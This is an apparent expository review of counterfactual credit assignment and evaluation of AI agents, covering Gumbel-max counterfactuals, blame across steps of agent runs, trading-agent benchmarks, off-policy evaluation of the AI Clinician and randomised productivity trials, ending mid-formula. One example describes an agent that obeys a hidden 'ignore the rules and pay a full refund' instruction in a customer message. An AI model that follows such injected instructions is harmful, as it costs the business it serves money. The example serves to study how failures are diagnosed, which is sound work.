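Outside a simulator there is no list of random numbers to reuse. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even an analyst who knows every probability exactly can't work out what would have happened in a single case.

In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Someone took the original action, and outcome 2 followed. To model this, a programmer could lay the four outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and draw a random point on the line. Outcome 2 means that the point fell between 0.25 and 0.5. If the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives outcome 3 under the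 alternative action's probabilities. If they lie in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Both orders reproduce all the probabilities, so no experiment could show which of them matches the world.

The switch to outcome 3 is odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and outcome 2 no less likely. Oberst and Sontag exclude such switches by adding a condition they call counterfactual stability. The result may change from one outcome to another only if the alternative action multiplies the new outcome's probability by more than the old one's. A model that meets this condition is the Gumbel-max model, which picks outcomes in the same way that Farzaneh and colleagues' language model picks words, with random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution. A modeller could also assume that a new action means an entirely new draw. The four assumptions give four different answers about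 the same case:

| Assumption | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes laid out 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Outcomes laid out 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| New draw | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Counterfactual stability is a plausible assumption, but data can't test it. When there are only two outcomes, it means that an action that helps on average never does harm. If we applied it to the 100 faults, we would conclude that 15 were fixed and none harmed, without any new evidence.

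The choice among these assumptions can change the estimated differences for individual runs, but not their average, which is the overall difference between the two policies. Oberst and Sontag use the single-case estimates mainly to choose which patients' records a doctor should review. In a simulated sepsis ward, reviewing records chosen this way helped expose dangerous assumptions in a learned treatment policy whose performance had been overestimated by the usual statistics.

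### Effects that pass through other agents

Changing an action also changes what everyone else does next. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate this effect from the action's effect on the environment. They also use a sepsis simulator, in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one case the treatment failed, but it would have had about an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. Some of that gain would have come from the patient's response to the different treatment, and some from changes in the clinician's and the AI's later decisions.

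To separate the two, the analysts simulate a run that keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the override. The chance of success in this run is about 37%. Of the total effect, 45.6% passes through the agents and the remaining 54.4% passes through the patient's condition.

If we measure the second part directly, by changing the treatment at step 10 and keeping every later decision as it really was, we get a different number, and the two parts don't necessarily add up to the total. An early change of treatment may help only if the doctors follow it up, and a run that keeps the later decisions fixed leaves out the follow-up.

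Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the result between the clinician and the AI. They tested this on 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separately measured effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. They suggest that in the sepsis case, a clinician who could foresee the patient's response but not the AI's would carry 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

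In a second experiment, a language model planner directs two robots that deliver objects. The analysts made one robot pick up a different object, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The method assigned the agents' entire share of the change in reward to that robot and none to the planner, because the planner can affect the world only through the robots. That follows from the definition, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the planner was unnecessary.

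These single-case figures also depend on an untestable assumption, similar to the Gumbel-max model, about how random numbers become events. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that ranges could replace the exact figures where the assumption is doubtful.

### Which step sank the run

Developers of language-model agents usually ask what caused a failure. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the loss, but that step only carried out the agent's earlier decision to pay.

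*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) proposes a way to find which decision made a run end badly. The software restores the agent's exact situation before a step, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the run still ends badly.

When the model chooses again at one step, it also chooses again at every later step. Suppose the agent decides to pay the refund in 30% of runs and always carries out its decision. Redrawing the decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the earlier, harmless look-up lowers it by the same amount, because the decision is redrawn too. Redrawing the refund command changes nothing, because the decision has already settled the outcome. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, which here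 is the decision.

Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process designed so that the middle step was decisive, and the rule identified that step. In a second artificial process, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley shares for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91. The one-step method does badly on this process because its effects add up to far more than that total. With the probabilities Shah used, redrawing from the first faulty step cuts failures by 91 points and redrawing from the second cuts them by 70. The point-of-commitment rule would assign all the blame to the second step, though both contributed equally.

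Redrawing a step from the same policy also has the same problem as measuring an agent against itself. If the agent falls for the hidden instruction every time, drawing again never changes the outcome, and no step appears to matter. The failures that Canale and Soulis collected were similar. Letting the same agent try again almost never fixed them, but a different action often did. Shah's software can also force a chosen action or swap in another model, which suits such cases better. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), in a survey of the field, describes a related method called *CausalFlow*, which replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the failure turns into a success.

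So far, the evidence for Causal Agent Replay comes from artificial processes and imitation tools. Models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical inputs even at their least random setting, so the software reports how often a replay matches the original. Using the same random numbers in both versions would isolate a step's own effect, but Shah leaves this for later work because it is hard to do once the two conversations have diverged.

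### A baseline for every step

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, July 2026) combines reruns, Shapley shares and an explicit baseline policy. It replaces some of a run's actions with actions drawn from the baseline policy, simulates what follows, and repeats this for many selections of actions to estimate each action's Shapley share. The simulation reuses the recorded outcome wherever its state and action match those of the recorded run, and otherwise draws a new one, which is the last of the four assumptions in the table.

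In one test of separating skill from luck, an agent's first choice leads either to a path where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. The method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-toss path. Li and colleagues then used the credits to train agents on a version with 100 steps. Several established methods did as well or better when the rewards had no noise, but Li and colleagues' method succeeded more often than all the others when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward.

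In another test, an agent must choose correctly at every step of a chain, and can give up at any point for a smaller reward. Every method started with a record of one perfect run. On chains longer than 10 steps, only the new method kept learning reliably, and only when combined with a memory that replayed the most informative stretches of past runs. However, it simulated 16 extra runs for each real one, so it needed fewer real runs but not less simulation overall.

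Li and colleagues also show that the credit each step receives depends on the choice of baseline. In a small grid world, an agent picks up a key at step 3, unlocks a door at step 8 and reaches its goal at step 13. When the baseline is random moves, nearly all the steps receive similar credit, because a random agent would probably get any of them wrong. The credit tapers off after the door, because random moves from there sometimes reach the goal. The other baseline is a simple navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It would have made the same moves after the door, so those steps receive almost no credit, and the credit is split equally among the earlier steps that the navigator would have got wrong.

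Picking up the key gets about as much credit as unlocking the door under both baselines. Under the performance difference lemma with an idle reference policy, picking up the key would get none, because an idle agent holding a key never opens the door. A developer who already has the navigator should use it as the baseline, because credit then goes to the steps the navigator can't do.

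## Historical records: trading agents and treatment policies

Most ways of dividing up a recorded run need a simulator, or at least the ability to restart the run, but evaluators of trading agents and medical treatment policies usually have to work from historical records. In both fields, an agent can look successful without adding anything, because share prices tend to rise over the years and most patients in intensive care survive with the treatment they already get.

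An agent that trades small amounts hardly moves prices, so the price record shows what any other small portfolio would have earned on the same days. A patient's record, by contrast, shows only the result of the treatment that patient received.

### Beta and alpha

The simplest baseline for a trading agent is buy-and-hold, which means buying a spread of shares on the first day and leaving them alone. An agent that keeps half its money in cash will usually trail this baseline in a rising market and beat it in a falling one, even if it picks shares at random. Analysts therefore split an agent's return with a regression:

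$$r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{cash}} = \alpha + \beta\,(r_{\text{market}} - r_{\text{cash}}) + \varepsilon.$$

Beta ($\beta$) is the agent's market exposure, or how far its return typically moves when the market moves by one point. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

Suppose that in one year cash earns 4%, the market 14% and the agent 10%, and that the agent's beta is 0.7. Its market exposure accounts for 0.7 × 10 = 7 points above cash. It earned only 6 points above cash, so its alpha is −1. An investor could have earned 11% by putting 70% of the money in an index fund and leaving the rest in cash. If the market falls by 20% the next year, the agent, with the same beta and alpha, returns 4 − (0.7 × 24) − 1 = −13.8%. It beats the market by about 6 points, although its choice of shares is no better than before.

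A factor regression adds terms for investing styles, such as favouring small companies, fast-growing ones or recent winners. Alpha is then the agent's net effect relative to a passive portfolio with the same exposures, so its value depends on which factors the analyst includes.

### A buy-and-hold return of 0.4%

In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in cash and made a decision every day. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them would have returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, with returns of up to 2.5%, and the worst lost 2.8%. The abstract nevertheless describes most models as struggling to beat this buy-and-hold baseline.

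The leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Kimi-K2 averaged 1.9% over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so its lead of 1.5 points could be due to chance. The simulation also left out trading costs, and this omission favours agents that trade over a baseline that buys once.

The list of available stocks also affected the results. With only five stocks to choose from, the models Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.6% and 5.7%. With ten, they gained 3.2% and 2.5%. Returns fell again with 20 and 30 stocks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger portfolios are harder for models to manage. But both models' returns rose and fell together as the list changed, which suggests that the stocks on each list explain much of the pattern. A buy-and-hold return for each list would have shown how much.

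In two further tests, every model did worse than buy-and-hold while the market fell and better while it rose. Agents with a beta above 1 would produce this pattern without any skill. But in the main test, every model's largest loss from a peak was smaller than the baseline's, which points to a beta below 1. Without a factor regression, we can't tell how much of the models' lead came from market exposure.

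### Market, style and selection in China

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, did separate exposure from stock picking. Ten models traded the 300 companies in a major Chinese share index from January 2024 to April 2026. Buy-and-hold returned 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. For each day, the researchers estimated what the market as a whole and each of nine styles had paid, and multiplied these amounts by the exposures of the agent's portfolio. They call the remainder selection alpha. These are the results for five of the models, in percentage points and averaged over runs:

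| Model | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | +18.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

All ten models gained from their market and style exposures, but nine had negative selection alpha, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had selection alpha close to zero. Kimi-K2.6 would have gained about 54 points from its exposures alone, but it lost more than that through its choice of stocks. The four models with the lowest selection alpha also traded the most, turning over their portfolios at least 73 times a year, compared with 44 times or fewer for the other six.

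A defender of the agents could object that style is a choice too, and that an agent that bought volatile shares before they rallied gets no credit for it in the selection column. The usual answer is that an investor could get the same style from a simple rule, without an agent. Zhu and colleagues also ran 18 conventional forecasting models that used only prices and trading volumes. The best of them returned 86.6%, compared with 85.3% for the best language model, and its largest loss from a peak was 7%, compared with the language model's 24%. One stretch of one market is too little evidence to tell whether an agent can choose styles well.

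### Ninety-one runs in three markets

In November 2026, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, reported a larger set of runs on American shares. Six models traded 56 large companies in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling one of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices, recent headlines and the state of its portfolio, and replied with orders that the simulator filled at the next morning's prices, with costs. These are some of the average returns, in per cent, from runs that hid the companies' names:

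| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |

All six models lost less than the index fund in 2022, but they held only 44% of their money in shares on average, so they would have lost less with any ordinary selection of shares. In 2020 they held 69% in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

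Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, company size, growth and momentum. None of the 91 alphas, the returns left unexplained by these factors, was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single run, because daily returns are so noisy that an alpha measured over one year would have to reach about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a useful average skill at picking shares unlikely.

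In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the return when the parts are added by size, ignoring their signs. A run with 7 points from exposure and −2 from alpha would count as 78%, so the other 22% isn't necessarily profit from skill.

The trend-following rule made more money than every model in 2026 and 2020, but it was one of five textbook rules in the comparison. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, less than several of the models, so an investor would have had to know in advance which rule to use.

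The models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models, and all used the same general prompt. The results may not hold for the largest models or for agents with private data. Zhu and colleagues tested some larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and also found little sign of skill at picking shares.

### Random shares from the same sector

A year's return is only one result, but a run contains many decisions, and an evaluator can compare each one with chance. For each of the 9,101 purchases and sales, Wang kept the day and the direction of the trade but replaced the share with a random one from the same sector, and repeated this 1,000 times. Like random play in games, this shows what an agent would score if its choices didn't matter.

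Agents with no skill at picking within a sector would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six ranked below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance.

Twenty trading days later, the shares that the agents bought had beaten the index fund by 1.01% on average, a statistically significant lead, but the shares they sold had beaten it by 0.94%. Without that comparison, the purchases would have looked skilful. The agents chose from a list of companies that are large today, and companies that became or stayed large have mostly done well, so even random choices from the list would have tended to beat the index.

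This control does not measure the benefit of choosing the right sector or the right day, because the random versions keep both. A second control kept each portfolio's daily weights but replaced its shares. The agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sector and at the 55th when they came from any sector, so the agents' choice of sectors may have helped a little.

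### Memory, late news and luck

A language model's training data may cover the period it is trading in. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular shares had moved during 20-day stretches of 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero. All six models were trained on data from after 2022, so any of them could have memorized two of the three test periods.

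StockBench avoided this problem by using only months after the models' training data ended. This makes the test short, and later models' training data may include information about those months. The Chinese benchmark instead replaced company names and dates with codes. In one experiment, a model received company names and dates but no prices. It bought shares when the names and dates were real, and kept all its money in cash when they were coded. To check the coding, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify companies and dates from the coded data. The most successful model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none identified both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

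Wang ran the same periods both blind and with real names. In the blind runs, codes replaced the names and dates, and every share price started at 100. Across 43 pairs of runs, real names raised the return by 1.3 points and beta by 0.21, but did not increase the number of significant alphas. The models seem to have held more shares when given real names, without choosing better ones. Real names also didn't make GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts more accurate, despite what it had memorized about 2022. Memorized information could still help a model more in another task.

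A backtest (a replay of past markets) can also accidentally give the agent information from the future. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. If the evaluator matches news to prices by date alone, the agent can buy at the 16:00 price after reading the announcement. A simple rule for trading on company results and forecasts earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when each headline appeared at its real time and the trade took place the next morning.

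Results also depend on luck. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the codes in blind runs, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a leaderboard with one run per model would often misrank the models.

An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what produced its return. The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, yet when Wang removed the headlines, returns changed by only −0.3 points (interval −3.4 to +2.7). The agents were more reliable at following instructions. A rule to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share holdings by 30 points on average. An agent with no alpha of its own might therefore still be useful to an investor with a good strategy.

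### The AI Clinician

In medicine, the best-known dispute over historical records concerns the AI Clinician, a treatment policy that researchers at Imperial College London and their colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors use both treatments but disagree about how much of each to give.

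*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes how the system works. The developers took the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. They sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and used reinforcement learning to find which doses seemed to lead to the best survival in each state.

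The developers then tested the policy on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's suggestions, and takes this as a sign that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians". Imperial College London's own announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. None of the patients in these comparisons had been treated on the system's advice.

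Lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched a policy's advice doesn't show that the advice would save lives. Suppose a policy always recommends moderate doses. The patients whose doctors chose a different dose will mostly be severely ill people who needed more, and those patients die more often whatever the dose.

### Weighting the patients who match

Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for such differences. It estimates how well one policy would perform from data collected while another was in use. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the standard method, importance sampling, which gives each past patient the weight

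$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state, $a_t$ is the treatment the patient received, $\pi_e$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the doctors' usual practice. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

If the new policy always recommends one dose in a given state, a patient gets a weight of zero unless the doctors gave the recommended dose at every decision. Suppose a patient needed two decisions, and doctors choose the recommended dose half the time in the first state and a fifth of the time in the second. A patient who received both recommended doses gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, standing for ten similar patients, nine of whom received a different dose at least once.

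Complete matches quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. Gottesman and colleagues worked with 19,275 sepsis patients, who averaged 13 decisions each. If doctors independently agreed with a policy half the time, about one patient in 8,000 would match throughout, leaving two or three patients to represent the whole group. The AI Clinician's developers used a weighted version of the method that divides by the sum of the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it can't supply information about treatments that hardly anyone received.

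Three of the AI Clinician's five developers were among Gottesman's co-authors, and their joint paper had already shown how uncertain such estimates were. It compared a learned policy with the doctors, with random treatment and with never treating anyone. Under one estimator, the learned policy appeared to have an advantage, although the ranges for the four policies overlapped. The advantage disappeared under a second estimator, which didn't use a model of patients' responses. An estimate based only on such a model put the learned policy's value even higher, above what the doctors would have achieved if every patient had survived.

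### No treatment and random treatment

A 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues included, as a control, a policy that never gave either drug. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the repeated evaluations.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this score was meaningless. The method discards every patient who received a drug, so it evaluates the no-treatment policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician didn't benefit in the same way, because on average it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

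The first part of the reply correctly explains why no treatment scored highly, and confirms that this method can give a harmful policy a high score when the right comparison patients are missing. Importance sampling can give extra weight to a very sick patient who went untreated only if the record contains one. The difference in doses shows that the AI Clinician didn't score well simply by withholding drugs, but it doesn't rule out other differences between patients whose treatment matched its advice and those whose treatment didn't.

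As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had used the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This makes the advice less unusual, but even when each recommended treatment is common, doctors' choices rarely match the recommendations over a whole stay. Their simulation of 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' usual practice predicted mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. Because the simulation followed usual practice, it tests the model well for treatments doctors normally gave but only weakly for those they seldom gave.

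Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made such controls part of a much larger test, with 17,550 evaluations of learned and naive policies on sepsis records. In the setting below, a policy loses points for signs of deterioration and for deaths, so scores closer to zero are better. The doctors' score is the actual result and the others are estimates:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimator |
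|---|---|---|
| Doctors (actual result) | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Learned policy (DQN) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Learned policy (IQL) | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random dosing scores higher than the doctors on the first estimator, and nearly as high as the better learned policy. The second estimator combines importance sampling with a model of outcomes, and every other policy scores higher than the doctors on it, including giving every patient the maximum dose. Luo and colleagues conclude that the estimators are unreliable in such cases, because doctors should do better than random dosing.

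The learned policies did generally beat the naive ones when the score depended only on whether patients survived, which is closer to the AI Clinician's own goal.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

More records would not remove confounding, in which something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a high dose cuts the death rate among severely ill patients from 50% to 40% and makes no difference to mild cases, 10% of whom die. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. Even though the dose saves lives, 32 + 2 = 34 of the 100 patients who receive it die, compared with 10 + 8 = 18 of the other 100.

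An analyst who knows how severe each patient's illness was can compare similarly ill patients and find the treatment's benefit. If the doctors judged severity from something not in the record, neither importance sampling nor a larger database will reveal that benefit. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment for this reason. Gottesman and colleagues saw an extreme form of this bias, with learned policies tending to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Hardly any such patients had gone untreated, so the records contained few deaths as evidence against this recommendation.

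The opposite problem is that doctors may treat similar patients too similarly. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) tried to predict how sepsis would progress, with and without information about the doctors' actions. In the preliminary results, the information didn't significantly improve the predictions, possibly because the doses varied too little to show what a different dose would do.

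Dividing time into fixed blocks can also hide a policy's weakness in handling irregularly timed decisions. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that policies trained on evenly spaced data adapted poorly to such decisions in a simulated trial. Evaluation on historical data divided in the same way didn't detect the problem. The AI Clinician used four-hour blocks, which its developers acknowledged were coarse.

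### After the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients before clinical use. Imperial has since registered at least two studies in working intensive-care units. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists the smaller one, with 15 planned participants. The other, *AI Clinician XP2*, was due to enrol 64 participants and finish in June 2023, but its registry entry was last updated in February 2023 and its status is unknown. Both studies are observational and do not randomly assign patients to treatment with or without the system, so neither could establish an effect on survival.

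The 2023 prescribing study showed doctors the system's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can measure whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients do better. Developers have continued to use the older kind of evidence. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* describes a later policy validated on nearly 11,000 past patients, again by comparing deaths according to whether their care had matched its recommendations.

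*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) found that prospective evaluations were still scarce in September 2026. The review recommends using historical records to find promising treatment patterns and to reject policies that recommend treatments with too little data behind them. A hospital can then run the system silently alongside normal care, and test it on patients if the results are good. Unlike old records, such a trial can measure the combined effect of the system and the doctors, who will accept some of its advice, change some and ignore the rest.

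## Randomised trials of people working with and without AI

Most of the work that companies give to AI agents would otherwise be done by people, more slowly or at greater cost. To measure what AI adds to such work, a company can compare people who are allowed to use it with people who are not. The company has to assign tasks to the two groups at random.

If a manager tosses a coin before each of 200 programming tasks to decide whether the developer may use AI, the two sets of tasks should be alike on average. The average time for the tasks without AI therefore estimates how long the tasks where AI was allowed would have taken without it. In about half of the tasks, developers do whatever they would do without AI, such as searching the web or asking a colleague, so the manager doesn't have to guess.

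Randomisation still leaves one of each task's two potential outcomes unobserved. If a task took 80 minutes with AI, nobody knows how long it would have taken without it. An average saving of 10 minutes could mean that AI shortened every task by 10 minutes, or that it shortened half of them by 40 minutes and lengthened the rest by 20.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed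 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

The developers had to define each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished submissions, but AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues instead measured the time each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

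Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Comparing the average times of the two groups gave an increase of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for this. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, so it helps to measure difficulty beforehand.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. By that later estimate, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it, but the measured figure was 119 minutes. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

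The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But a likely reason they misjudged AI's effect is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

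The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing developers to use AI. This differs slightly from the effect of using it, because developers chose not to use it in about a sixth of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, and the size of those projects, contributed to the slowdown. They warned that the result might not hold for small new projects or for better models, and much better models have since come out.

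### The developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the results in February 2026 and at the same time explained why they didn't trust them:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
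|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates are time savings, but both intervals include zero. The bigger problem arose before tasks were randomly assigned, because more developers than before refused to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

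Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 95 minutes each and four would take 50, a saving of 23% across all ten. If the developer keeps the four out of the trial because they would be tedious by hand, the trial will show a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes this estimate correct for the six remaining tasks, but it is too low for the developer's work as a whole.

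This argument assumes that AI helps more with the tasks people hold back. The developers expect that it does, but their expectations about AI in 2025 were badly wrong. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives the assumption some support. It estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The difference is only suggestive, because TFD tried several cut-offs before settling on an hour and gave no uncertainty intervals. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those AI had helped most. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that would push this estimate up.

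METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks the lower rate probably worsened the selection effect, but it attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

Other problems appeared after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, work without AI will look quicker than it is. Time also became hard to measure, because developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and the developer spends 10 minutes instructing it and checking the result, the task could be recorded as taking 10 minutes or an hour.

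METR concluded, mainly from what the participants said, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the trial's data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Nine successes among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, in which participants were still willing to work without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of biology tasks, and dropouts counted as not completing it.

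In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without AI. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. A later analysis pooled all the tasks, including those outside the core set, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 that also includes no effect. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result can't set a limit on how much current models would help.

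Novices gained much more when answering questions at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both studies had a control group, but they measured different outcomes, so a large gain in answering questions doesn't establish a gain in practical work.

### Forty-six tasks in a hundred

AI companies often report a simpler measure, how often agents finish a job by themselves. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a report on its researchers' use of coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four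 to eight hours.

These are gross scores with no control group. They are good evidence that agents can now do a lot of this work, but a researcher would otherwise have done much of it. What the agents add depends on how much of the researcher's time they free. If a task takes $h$ hours by hand, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ hours, the average saving per task is

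$$p\,h - c,$$

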